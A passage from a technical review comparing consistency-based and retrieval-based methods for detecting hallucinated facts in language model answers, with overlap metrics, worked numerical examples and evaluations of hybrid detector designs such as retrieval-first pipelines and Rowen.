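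Picking the best method for each set after seeing the results also inflates the scores of both checks, which averaging each method over all twelve columns avoids. On average, SEU, the best consistency method, scores 0.65, as does the better of the two retrieval methods that need no training. The better BERT judge scores 0.69, but so does a simple measure based on token probabilities. On these questions, an untrained retrieval check did about as well as a consistency check, and one with a trained judge did somewhat better.

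Su and colleagues also argue that finding the right evidence is the main bottleneck for retrieval, because adding the answer to the search query improved the results. Results improved in 15 of 24 comparisons, but the average AUROC rose by less than 0.01. The low scores on bridge questions support their view better. These questions often need two documents, and a keyword search that returns three passages can easily miss one of them.

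UniFact probably did not test consistency checks at their best. It left out the prompting version of SelfCheckGPT, which was the strongest in Manakul and colleagues' tests. Semantic entropy averaged 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. It scored 0.53 with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, while *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.71 for the same model and dataset. It is unclear why the scores differ, but answers of up to 30 tokens can include extra details, which can split correct answers into separate groups.

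### Three measures of overlap

AUROC measures how well each method performs on its own. To measure overlap, Su and colleagues took every pair of methods and recorded which answers each method judged correctly, either by flagging a wrong answer or by passing a right one. They then calculated three figures.

The first, disagreement, is the share of answers that exactly one of the two methods judges correctly. The second, synergy gain, is how much more accurate a user would be than the better method if they always knew which method to trust. The third, the error correction rate, is the share of one method's mistakes that the other method gets right, averaged over both directions.

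Suppose that, of ten answers, the consistency check is right about answers 1 to 7 and the retrieval check is right about answers 1 to 4, 8 and 9.

- They disagree on answers 5 to 9, so the disagreement is 5/10, or 0.5.
- At least one is right about nine answers, and the better one is right about seven, so the synergy gain is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.
- The retrieval check is right about two of the consistency check's three mistakes, and the consistency check is right about three of the retrieval check's four. The error correction rate is (2/3 + 3/4)/2, or about 0.71.

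In UniFact, disagreement, synergy gain and error correction rate were all highest for pairs that combined a retrieval method with a method that uses no source. Disagreement was 0.428 for these mixed pairs, 0.315 for pairs of methods without a source and 0.379 for pairs of retrieval methods. In the same order, the synergy gains were 0.144, 0.118 and 0.102, and the error correction rates were 0.634, 0.503 and 0.496. Su and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of check are "genuinely complementary".

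### Opposed strengths or unrelated mistakes?

"Complementary" could mean that each check is especially good where the other is weak, or only that their mistakes are unrelated. High disagreement doesn't show which meaning applies. Two people who judge every answer by tossing a coin disagree about half the time, more than the average for any of the three groups of pairs in UniFact.

Suppose two methods are both right with probability *a* and their mistakes are unrelated. The first is right and the second wrong with probability *a*(1 − *a*), and the reverse is equally likely, so their disagreement is

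*D* = 2*a*(1 − *a*).

A disagreement of 0.428 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.69. If the two methods err independently, the error correction rate should also be about 0.69, but the measured rate was 0.634.

The two measured figures together give a better estimate of the accuracy. If the methods are equally accurate, half of the disagreement is the share of answers that one gets wrong and the other gets right. Dividing this by the error correction rate *R* gives the share of all answers that a method gets wrong:

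1 − *a* = *D*/(2*R*).

For the mixed pairs, this is 0.428/1.268, or about 0.34, so the accuracy is about 0.66. The table compares the measured figures with the figures expected at the estimated accuracy if mistakes were unrelated.

| Pairs of methods | Estimated accuracy | Disagreement, measured | Disagreement if unrelated | Error correction, measured | Error correction if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
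| Both without a source | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Both retrieval | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| One of each | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Methods of the same kind share many mistakes. Methods of different kinds seem to make nearly unrelated mistakes, which overlap only slightly more than they would by chance. The measured error correction rate for the mixed pairs is slightly below 0.66. It would be above 0.66 if each method did better than usual where the other failed.

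Using both methods is still useful when their mistakes are unrelated. By these estimates, each method misjudges about 34% of the answers, but both misjudge only about 12%. However, they disagree on 43%, and the two verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which one to trust.

The calculation is rough because it assumes that the two methods in a pair are equally accurate, which they are not. The difference in their accuracy equals the disagreement minus twice the synergy gain, and averages 0.428 − 0.288 = 0.14 for the mixed pairs. Allowing for a gap of this size changes the expected error correction rate only from 0.66 to 0.67, so the conclusion stands. The estimates also combine different models, question sets and methods, so strong overlap in some could cancel out opposed strengths in others.

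More importantly, only 28 of the 52 mixed pairs compare a consistency check with a retrieval check. The 52 pairs combine 13 methods that use no source with four retrieval methods, and not all of the 13 compare samples. Su and colleagues also don't say what cut-off they used to turn each score into a verdict, and a badly chosen cut-off creates disagreement by itself. They could answer the question directly by recalculating the figures for those 28 pairs and stating the cut-offs.

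### Examples from UniFact

Su and colleagues chose examples that show how each kind of check goes wrong. In one, the model was asked who plays Cindy Lou Who in the Grinch story and correctly named Taylor Momsen, who played her in the 2000 film. A search using only the question found nothing about Momsen, and the judge flagged the answer as a hallucination. When the search also included the answer, it found a passage naming her, and the judge accepted the answer.

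In another example, the model's answer named Michel Legrand and Al Burton as the composers of the theme of the television series *S.W.A.T.* The composer was Barry De Vorzon. The judge passed the answer when the search found no passage about the composer, but flagged it when given a passage that named De Vorzon.

The same gap in the evidence therefore led to a false alarm about Momsen and a missed error about the *S.W.A.T.* theme. The sensible verdict in both cases was "undecided", but the judge's prompt required a number between 0 and 1 and included an instruction to treat unsupported information as a hallucination. The judge followed this instruction only for Momsen.

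Methods that did not use a source had trouble with wordy answers. Asked whether Awolnation or Foo Fighters formed first, the model correctly said Foo Fighters, then added that Dave Grohl had formed the band in 1994 after Nirvana broke up. The detector flagged the answer because its wording was uncertain. It also flagged a correct answer that named John Ford as the director of *Stagecoach* and then praised the film. It correctly passed short statements, such as that the United States has 50 states.

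It isn't clear how far the Foo Fighters example applies to consistency checks. Su and colleagues don't name the detector, but they describe the easy cases as having low token uncertainty, which suggests a method based on token probabilities. A check that compares meanings should detect that every sample names the same band. It can still fail if only some of the samples mention 1994, as semantic entropy did with the launch date of BSkyB's digital service.

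None of these examples shows one check correcting the other, because Su and colleagues give only one kind of verdict for each answer. If the model named different composers when asked again about *S.W.A.T.*, a consistency check would have caught the error that the search missed. The consistency check would also have missed it if the model always named Legrand and Burton.

### Counting only the wrong answers

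The overlap figures from UniFact include false alarms on correct answers. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) uses a narrower measure, the share of wrong answers that exactly one of two methods flags. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which one method flags 70, another flags 60, and both flag 45. The first method alone flags 25 and the second alone flags 15, so the disagreement is 40/100 = 0.40. Both methods miss the other 15.

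Chauhan tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions from each of four datasets. The study compared consistency methods, which used five samples drawn at temperature 1, with a judge model that rated the answer from its own knowledge. The judge was the answering model itself, one of the other two, or Claude Sonnet 4.6. It consulted no documents, so this is closer to asking a second model than to a retrieval check, but it shows how far an outside opinion overlaps with a consistency check. The table gives the results of the best method of each kind on two of the datasets.

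| Dataset | Answering model | Consistency, AUROC | Judge, AUROC | Wrong answers that only one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 23% |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.65 | 31% |
| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.63 | 50% |
| PopQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 29% |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.73 | 39% |

On TriviaQA, the consistency check was much worse with GPT-4o and Gemini than with Llama. Chauhan attributes this to a shift towards errors that the model repeats with confidence, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that inconsistent errors become rarer in larger models. But on PopQA, the consistency check was better with GPT-4o and Gemini than with Llama. Results from small models are therefore an unreliable guide to larger ones, and whether the check gets better or worse depends on the questions.

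The two methods can agree closely while doing little or no better than guessing. SelfAware, another of the datasets, contains questions that nobody can answer. Only 4.4% of GPT-4o's wrong answers on it were flagged by one method but not the other, yet the AUROC was 0.50 for the consistency check and 0.53 for the judge, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing.

Chauhan also reports that most of the disagreement between the consistency check and the judge involved errors that the model repeated, which the judge flagged and the consistency check passed. This pattern doesn't establish that the two checks have opposed strengths, because it could also arise if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose the model repeats 50 of its 100 errors and varies the other 50, which the consistency check catches. If the judge catches 70% of each kind, it catches 35 repeated errors that the consistency check misses,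 and misses 15 varying errors that the consistency check catches. Repeated errors then account for 35 of the 50 disagreements, even though the judge catches both kinds at the same rate.

### Questions that need reasoning

Which check does better also depends on whether a source contains the answer. Tong and colleagues compared several detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions from TriviaQA and three other sets. ScientistQA asks which of two scientists fits a set of clues, GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and DROP asks for counting or calculation based on a passage.

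The evidence-based method was MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a text supports a statement. On ScientistQA, Tong and colleagues gave it the scientists' full profiles, so no search was involved. They tested it in two forms. The unilateral form assesses only the language model's answer, while the contrastive form also considers the competing answer. The table gives AUROC values.

| Method | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
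|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| MiniCheck, unilateral | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

MiniCheck was nearly perfect on ScientistQA in its contrastive form, but there the evidence was complete and already at hand. On GSM8K, it was barely better than guessing. No encyclopedia describes the invented situation in an arithmetic problem, but a model that miscalculates may well get a different result on the next attempt, and SelfCheckGPT can detect that inconsistency.

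Tong and colleagues attribute such differences to the kinds of error in each dataset. They classified every error by separately testing what the model knew and by having it answer repeatedly. On TriviaQA, 48% of the errors came from "wrong knowledge", where the model had learned something false, and only 2% from unstable reasoning. On GSM8K, the figures were 7% and 20%. In their account, errors from wrong knowledge need to be checked against a source, because the model can be confident and consistent about them, while unstable reasoning shows up as disagreement between samples.

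This account fits the GSM8K results, but it doesn't easily explain those on ScientistQA, where only 5% of the errors came from wrong knowledge, yet evidence helped more than on any other dataset. A simpler explanation is that the profiles contained the answers, so they could expose errors whatever the cause. Tong and colleagues also warn that the percentages are not strictly comparable, because the tests differed between datasets.

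### Longer answers

Nearly all of these tests use answers with one main claim. Checking a long answer for consistency involves further choices, such as whether to score claims or sentences. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several consistency methods on long answers from several models, including answers to 400 new questions about science and geography. Scoring individual claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences. The simple method of asking whether each sampled response implies the claim did at least as well as more complicated ones.

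In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), self-evaluation worked moderately well on the short-answer questions in TriviaQA but much worse on long text. A ranking of detectors based on short questions, such as UniFact's, may therefore change when the answers are longer.

Another problem is that a consistency check on a long chain of reasoning may respond only to the conclusion. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), using ten samples per question from each of five models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. In one test, they replaced the final answer in every sample with the correct one and left the reasoning as it was. In another, they deleted the steps that stated the answer. Neither change should much affect a detector that assesses the reasoning, but the AUROC of several existing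 detectors changed considerably, so those detectors had been relying largely on the final answers.

The two checks may not assess the same claims in such text. Ten samples can agree on a conclusion while one of them cites a false date. A retrieval check that splits the text into claims can catch this error, but a consistency check that mainly compares conclusions will probably miss it.

These studies of long text only compare methods that use no source, so they don't show which errors a retrieval check would have caught. A fair comparison would need human labels. Researchers often label long answers with a retrieval check such as VeriScore, which gives an advantage to any similar check being tested. Mündler and colleagues' hand-labelled descriptions come closest. They show how many contradictions no source could settle, but not how many false claims a source would have exposed when the model's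 sentences agreed.

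## How can the two checks be combined?

A hybrid detector can run both checks on every claim and average the scores. It can instead search for a source first and use another signal only if the verdict is undecided, or draw samples first and search only if they disagree. A fourth design gives retrieved text to the model that writes the samples. The designs need different numbers of searches and samples, and they differ greatly in how they handle an error that the model repeats in every sample.

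### Averaging two scores

Let *C* be a score from a consistency check and *R* a score from a retrieval check, both between 0 and 1, with higher values more suspicious. The hybrid score is

*H* = *λC* + (1 − *λ*)*R*,

where the weight *λ* sets how much each check counts. With *λ* = 0.5, this is a plain average.

Averaging the two scores can make a true claim look more suspicious than a false one that the source contradicts. If three of ten samples repeat the false date for Glover Teixeira's citizenship, 25 November 2023, *C* is 0.7. If a judge model that reads the Wikipedia article gives *R* = 0.9, the average is 0.8. If all ten samples repeat the date, *C* falls to 0 and the average to 0.45. A true claim scores higher, at 0.55, if its samples differ in minor details (*C* = 0.6) and the search finds nothing useful (*R* = 0.5).

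Su and colleagues also used UniFact to test four pairs of methods, each combining a retrieval method with one that uses no source. They averaged the two methods' scores with equal weights, which they did not tune to each dataset. The table gives AUROC values averaged over the six question sets and both models (Llama and Qwen).

| Retrieval method | Other signal | Retrieval alone | Other signal alone | Average of the two |
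|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Token entropy | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Trained judge, search by question | Token entropy | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Trained judge, search by question | EUBHD (token probabilities) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Trained judge, search by question and answer | MIND (hidden states) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Three of the four pairs did better on average than either part alone, but results varied across individual question sets. The prompted judge combined with token entropy beat both of its parts in six of twelve cases, tied with the better part in one and did worse than it in five. On Qwen's TriviaQA answers, the average scored 0.86, while the parts scored 0.81 and 0.70. On Llama's answers to comparison questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, token entropy alone scored 0.76, and averaging it with a judge that scored 0.57 lowered the result to 0.69. Averaging helps when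 both scores carry information about the same answers, but a weak score can make the average worse than the stronger score alone.

None of these pairs contains a consistency check. Token entropy and EUBHD use the probabilities of the words in one answer, and MIND uses hidden states. The results support combining a source with some signal from the model, but they are only indirect evidence for combining a source with agreement between samples. SEU, the best of UniFact's methods that compare samples, has about the same average AUROC as EUBHD and MIND, so combining it with a source might work about as well. Su and colleagues could test this without generating new answers, because they already have both sets of scores.

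### Retrieval first

A system that searches first avoids the problem with the averaged Teixeira score, because it treats a contradiction by the source as final. Su and colleagues built such a pipeline:

1. The system searches Wikipedia using the question and the answer together.
2. The prompted judge labels the answer "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information".
3. If the label is "supported" or "contradicted", the system accepts it.
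4. If the label is "not enough information", the system ignores the retrieved text and uses a signal from the model, such as token entropy.

The next table compares the pipeline with the best averaged pair and the best of the seventeen single methods for each question set. All values are AUROC, shown to three decimals because some gaps are small.

| Question set | Llama: single | Llama: averaged | Llama: pipeline | Qwen: single | Qwen: averaged | Qwen: pipeline |
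|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.822 | 0.788 | 0.747 | 0.803 | 0.757 |
| PopQA | 0.826 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 0.813 | 0.807 | 0.810 |
| TriviaQA | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.812 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
| HotpotQA comparisons | 0.754 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.769 | 0.823 | 0.749 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA comparisons | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.724 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA bridge | 0.699 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.496 |

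A hybrid scores highest in ten of the twelve cases. The exceptions are Qwen's answers to PopQA and to the 2WikiMultihopQA comparison questions. On Qwen's answers to the bridge questions, the hybrid's lead is too small to be meaningful. The best hybrid varies from one set to the next, so a user who must choose one in advance can't count on these maximum scores.

The pipeline scores highest in only three cases, all with Llama, but its average of 0.76 is the highest of any method. The best single method averages 0.69. The average is more useful than the number of wins for someone who doesn't know which questions will come up.

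One result suggests the fallback isn't the only reason for the pipeline's success. On Llama's PopQA answers, the prompted judge had an AUROC of 0.49 and token entropy 0.59, and their average scored 0.54. The pipeline scored 0.81 with the same judge. The judge normally has to score every answer, but in the pipeline it can leave an answer undecided. Much of the gain may come from no longer forcing those verdicts, whatever signal replaces them. A simple test would be to give every undecided answer a score of 0.5 and see how far the AUROC falls, but Su and colleagues don't report this test.

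The pipeline did no better than guessing on Qwen's answers to bridge questions, scoring 0.496. The judge alone scored 0.51 and token entropy 0.50, so the pipeline fell back from one uninformative signal to another. MIND scored 0.72 on the same answers and would have been a much better fallback. The choice of fallback should depend on how well it works on the claims that searches fail to settle, which are probably more obscure than average.

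The pipeline also depends on the judge identifying when its evidence is insufficient. In Pavlíček and colleagues' tests, the judge often failed to do this when it could search all of Wikipedia. A retrieval-first system would have accepted those verdicts without using the fallback.

Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, separately tested whether a detector given a question and a passage can predict if the passage contains an answer. They used SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions can't be answered from the passage supplied. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained for the task reached an AUROC of 0.96, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.91 without task-specific training. Scores based on the answering model's uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.59. A system should therefore have a capable model read the evidence to decide whether it is sufficient, rather than measure how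 unsure the answering model is. Accuracy in use is likely to be lower, because real search results are messier than a single short passage.

### Consistency first

Searching for every claim is slow, and irrelevant results can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A system can sample several answers first and search only if they disagree. *Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a system, called Rowen. Unlike the hybrids in UniFact, Rowen corrects answers as well as flagging them, so its published scores measure the final answers.

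Rowen varies the question instead of just repeating it, to catch some of the errors that repetition misses. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) first reasons its way to an answer, then writes six rewordings of the question and translates them into Chinese. It answers each version at temperature 0 in both languages. The cross-language score is the share of the six pairs in which the English and Chinese answers agree. The idea is that a multilingual model doesn't learn exactly the same facts in each language, so an error it makes in English may not appear in Chinese. A second model, Qwen-Max, also answers the six English questions, which gives a cross-model score. Rowen adds the two scores, weighting the second. If the total is below a threshold, ChatGPT writes search queries, reads the Google results and revises its reasoning and answer. Otherwise, the first answer stands.

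Ding and colleagues also kept the search step and replaced the trigger with other detectors. The table shows their results on two datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. A fine-tuned model scored the answers to these questions for truthfulness. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| What triggers a search | TruthfulQA score | Questions searched | StrategyQA accuracy | Questions searched |
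|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ChatGPT alone) | 47.9 | 0% | 61.4 | 0% |
| Token entropy from Llama 2 7B | 52.2 | 59.0% | 72.0 | 26.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT, versions combined | 53.1 | 51.3% | 69.5 | 30.0% |
| SAC3, all checks | 52.2 | 20.8% | 67.0 | 24.5% |
| Rowen, both scores | 59.3 | 23.0% | 75.6 | 20.0% |

Rowen produced the best answers on both datasets and ran a search on less than a quarter of the questions. With SelfCheckGPT as the trigger, the system ran a search on about half of the TruthfulQA questions and still gave worse answers. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of consistency check matters in this design, although each trigger had its own threshold, and changing the threshold would have changed both columns.

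Rowen saves fewer searches than the percentages suggest. It made 1.5 searches per TruthfulQA question on average, compared with 12.5 for FacTool, a checker that gathers evidence for each claim. Only 23% of the questions led to a search, so those questions took six or seven searches each on average, which fits a design that writes queries for all six rewordings. On StrategyQA, Rowen averaged 0.5 searches per question and FacTool averaged 11.6.

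On TruthfulQA, Rowen leads its best competitor by about 4 points. That competitor is LUQ, which also uses samples to decide when to search and scored 55.1. Ding and colleagues report a 16.74% lead over the strongest competing method, but this is a relative gain over a method that scored 50.8 in the same table, in which several copies of the model debate the answer.

Even Rowen's trigger missed many errors. It classified only 59% of the TruthfulQA answers correctly, and 73% of those on StrategyQA. ChatGPT alone was untruthful on about 52 of every 100 TruthfulQA questions. If Rowen's first answers were untruthful about as often, at least 29 of every 100 questions got a wrong first answer and no search, because the system searched on only 23. TruthfulQA is hard for any consistency check because its questions target false beliefs that are common in the training text, so the same error may appear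 when the question is asked in a second language or of a second model.

### Does selective search cost accuracy?

Rowen's main results don't include a version that searches for every question, so they don't show whether selective search performs worse. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison using Llama 2 7B.

SeaKR answers a question in steps. Before each step, it drafts the next sentence twenty times and compares the drafts through the model's hidden states at the end of each one, instead of through their wording. The comparison uses the determinant of a matrix that holds the similarity between every pair of drafts. The case of two drafts shows how it works. If their hidden states are arrows of length 1 with an angle *θ* between them, the similarity is cos *θ*, and the determinant is

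1 − cos² *θ* = sin² *θ*.

This is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. With twenty drafts, the determinant likewise grows as the arrows spread out in more directions. If the score exceeds a threshold, SeaKR searches Wikipedia and retrieves three passages. It then repeats the measurement with each passage in the prompt and keeps the one that makes the drafts agree most.

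In one example, the question was whether the film-maker Alejandro Jodorowsky or the director Philip Saville lived longer. The model drafted a sentence that gave Jodorowsky's date of birth as 7 July 1929. The score was −4.4, above the threshold of −6, so SeaKR searched. The search engine's first result was an interview about a film he couldn't finance. The second gave his date of birth as 17 February 1929, and SeaKR chose it because it reduced the spread most.

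The next table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the known answer for 500 questions from each dataset. Each row after the first changes one part of SeaKR.

| Version | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaKR | 31.4 | 27.4 | 25.6 |
| Search at every step | 29.0 | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Ask the model whether it knows enough | 27.0 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| Use the search engine's first passage | 29.2 | 26.2 | 24.8 |

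Selective search did not reduce accuracy compared with searching every time. It gained the equivalent of twelve questions on 2WikiMultihopQA, three on HotpotQA and one on Natural Questions, which is too little to be a reason for choosing this design. Selecting a better passage helped about as much on 2WikiMultihopQA and more on the other two datasets.

The comparison measures accuracy, not the number of searches avoided, and the trigger also takes computation. SeaKR generates twenty drafts to decide whether to make one keyword search of a stored copy of Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues say the drafts take about as long as one because they can run in parallel, but they still need more computation than one draft, and probably far more than the search. A consistency trigger makes more sense when each search costs money or when a large model has to read long results. SeaKR's trigger also needs access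 to the model's hidden states, which commercial models don't provide.

In FIRE, EAVer, and the two-stage method of Xue and colleagues, the second stage never checks an error that the first stage missed. The same is true of Rowen and SeaKR.

### A worked comparison

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much the order matters. Suppose a model has written 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. It repeats 80 of the false claims in every sample and varies the other 120. The other assumptions are:

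- The consistency check flags 90% of the varying errors (108), none of the repeated ones and 15% of the 800 true claims (120).
- A search finds usable evidence for 70% of claims, whether they are true, false but varying, or false and repeated.
- With usable evidence, the retrieval check catches 90% of errors and never rejects a true claim.
- If a search finds no usable evidence, the verdict of the consistency check stands.

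A system that samples first sends 228 claims to the search engine, of which 108 are errors and 120 are correct. Even a perfect retrieval check would then catch only 108 of the 200 errors, because the other 92 never reach it. With the assumed retrieval check, the search finds evidence on about 76 of the 108 errors, and the check catches 68 of those. The other 32 have no evidence and stay flagged, so the system catches about 100 errors in total.

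A system that searches first finds evidence for 140 of the 200 errors and catches 126 of them. It then uses the consistency check on the other 60. That check catches 54% of errors overall (108 of 200). At that rate, it would catch about 32 of the 60, bringing the total to about 158.

| | Consistency first | Retrieval first |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that need samples | 1,000 | 300 |
| Claims that need a search | 228 | 1,000 |
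| False claims caught | About 100 | About 158 |
| True claims flagged | 36 | 36 |

When sampling comes first, the search clears true claims that the consistency check flagged by mistake (84 of 120 in this example), but it also clears about 8 false ones. It can supply corrections, but it finds no new errors. When the search comes first, the extra 772 searches catch 58 more errors, or about one for every 13 searches.

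That is probably worthwhile for a medical leaflet but may not be for a casual chat. At ten samples per claim, the consistency-first system runs fewer searches but generates 10,000 short answers, compared with 3,000 for the retrieval-first system, so it isn't necessarily cheaper to run.

The result is sensitive to how many claims the sources cover and how many errors the model repeats. If sources cover only 20% of claims, retrieval first catches about 122 errors and consistency first about 106, and each additional error that retrieval first catches takes about 47 searches. If the model repeats 160 of its 200 errors instead of 80, consistency first catches only about 33, while retrieval first still catches about 137. Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors make up a larger share of the total in larger models, which favours retrieval first.

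Assuming that evidence is equally available for both kinds of error may overstate how many errors retrieval catches, because the mistakes that models repeat may also be common on the web. If so, running retrieval first would catch fewer than 158 errors, but it would still catch more than running the consistency check first unless retrieval caught almost none of the errors that the consistency check passes.

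A user of a consistency-first system can estimate how many false claims it accepts by running a few extra searches on a random sample of the claims it would otherwise accept. In the example, 92 of the 772 accepted claims are false, so a sample of 100 would include about 12 false claims, and searching would catch 7 or 8 of them on the same assumptions. A user who finds that many can switch to searching first.

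### Choosing a check by its cost

Sampling also takes a lot of compute, so some systems try to predict which claims need a compute-intensive check before running any check. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes a router in which a classifier estimates the risk of an error from features such as the text's length, complexity and subject, and whether it contains numbers or citations. The router sends low-risk answers to a method that uses little compute and no source, medium-risk answers to an entailment model that compares them with text already supplied, and high-risk answers to a full retrieval check.

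Cherif reports that only 20% of answers needed the retrieval check. Compared with running that check on every answer, the router halved the average cost and lowered AUROC by 0.1%. The test used eight questions from each of three datasets, which is far too few to support such a precise figure for the change in AUROC. If a model answers four of eight questions correctly, there are only 16 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to rank, and reversing one pair changes the AUROC by about 0.06.

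The comparison also makes the router look better than it should, because the retrieval check used as the standard averaged an AUROC of only 0.66. The medium-cost entailment check averaged 0.88. On those figures, a user would do better to send every answer to the entailment check than to use the router. But the entailment check needs a text to compare the answer with, and a user asking an open question may not have one.

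The low scores for consistency checks in the same study deserve little weight. Semantic entropy scored 0.45 on average, but each question had only two samples. Two samples either agree or disagree, so the measure could take only two values and couldn't rank answers finely.

Routing claims by predicted risk is a reasonable idea, but it still lacks good evidence. It also adds another blind spot, since a short, simple sentence with no numbers can be false and would go to the check that uses the fewest resources. A convincing test would need to use hundreds of questions per subject and report separately how many repeated errors the router sends to each check.

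### Adding retrieved text to the samples

In the designs described so far, the model generates its samples from memory alone. Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani instead gave the model a web page to read before it generated the samples (*Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, 2025).

Their system sends the user's question to Google and extracts the text of the first result. It cuts the text into 256-character pieces and selects the five closest in meaning to the question. Llama 3.2 3B then answers the question five times at temperature 1 with these pieces in the prompt. SelfCheckGPT scores the original answer against the five new ones, and the system labels the original answer true or false by comparing its score with a cut-off.

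This can expose an error that a model repeats. If the page gives November 2020 as the date Teixeira became a citizen, all five samples should give that date too, and the original answer of 25 November 2023 will conflict with them. If the page doesn't mention his citizenship, the model answers from memory and the method works like an ordinary comparison of samples.

The researchers tested three versions of SelfCheckGPT on 100 questions from each of three datasets of labelled answers. The table shows accuracy without retrieved text, then with it. Guessing would give about 50%.

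| SelfCheckGPT version | FactAlign | FactBench | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar sentence | 59 / 61 | 61 / 60 | 56 / 59 |
| Entailment | 67 / 67 | 64 / 69 | 67 / 71 |
| Prompting | 62 / 65 | 57 / 63 | 69 / 68 |

Retrieved text improved six of the nine results, left one unchanged and lowered two, for an average gain of 2.3 points. Each point represents one question, so any one of these changes could be due to chance, but the general direction is encouraging. Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute the lower scores to their search, which used only the first result and sometimes reached pages that block automated visitors.

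The experiment provides less evidence about consistency checks than its use of SelfCheckGPT suggests. Llama 3.2 3B wrote all the samples, but other models, such as ChatGPT, wrote the answers being checked, so even the version without retrieval measured agreement between different models. With retrieval, the samples also depend on the web page, so agreement with them partly measures whether the answer fits the source.

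The samples may not be needed at all, since the answer could be compared directly with the retrieved text. In the study's closest test of this, Llama 3.2 3B judged the answer with the retrieved text and up to ten worked examples in the prompt. That method scored 54 to 65, while the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT with retrieved text scored 67 to 71. But the two methods used different judges as well as different texts. Running the entailment model once on the five samples and once on the five pieces of web text would show whether the samples add anything.

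Feeding the source into the samples also removes the main benefit of using two checks, that they fail for different reasons. If the source is about another person with the same name, all five samples can repeat its details, and a correct answer will look false. If the source contains the same mistake as the original answer, the samples will match it and the mistake will look correct. A system that keeps some samples free of retrieved text can at least detect when the source changes the model's answer, and then refer the conflict to a person or search again.

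### Answers that already use retrieved text

Many chatbots now retrieve documents before they answer. An answer can be wrong because it departs from the documents or because the documents are wrong, and agreement between samples does not distinguish these cases. If a retrieved document gives a false date, the model will probably repeat it in every sample.

A judge that reads the source text can detect unsupported answers much better than the answering model's uncertainty does. Parchiev and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer questions about SQuAD 2.0 passages. Uncertainty scores detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69, even when the researchers combined several scores. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.85 by comparing the answer with the passage, and a Qwen3-4B judge trained for the task reached 0.87. Without that training, Qwen3-4B reached only 0.64 as a judge, so reading the source helps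 only if the judge is good enough.

They also tested two checks in a system that answers questions from a record of past conversations. The first tests whether the retrieved notes are enough to answer the question, and the second tests whether the finished answer follows from those notes. If either check fails, the system can search again or decline to answer. Qwen3.5-35B wrote the answers and GPT-5.4-mini ran the checks.

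With both checks, the system's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, but it declined to answer 35.9% of all questions. Out of every 100 questions, the unchecked system gave about 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones. The checked system gave about 51 right answers and 13 wrong ones and declined the other 36. The checks therefore removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and about a fifth of the right ones.

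## What can be checked when there is no source to consult?

An undecided verdict doesn't show why the search failed. The record may not exist yet, the checker may not be allowed to see it, or the search may be unable to find it. A hybrid detector that falls back on a consistency check usually treats these cases alike, although they need different remedies.

| Why there is no source | Example | What would allow a retrieval check |
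|---|---|---|
| No record exists yet | The winner of an election in 2028 | Waiting for the result |
| The record is closed | A patient's hospital file | Permission, or a checker that runs inside the hospital |
| The search can't find the record | An official mentioned only in an old Basque newspaper | Scanning, translation or a better search |

Only the missing record rules out retrieval in principle, because no amount of access or searching can produce it.

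### Forecasts

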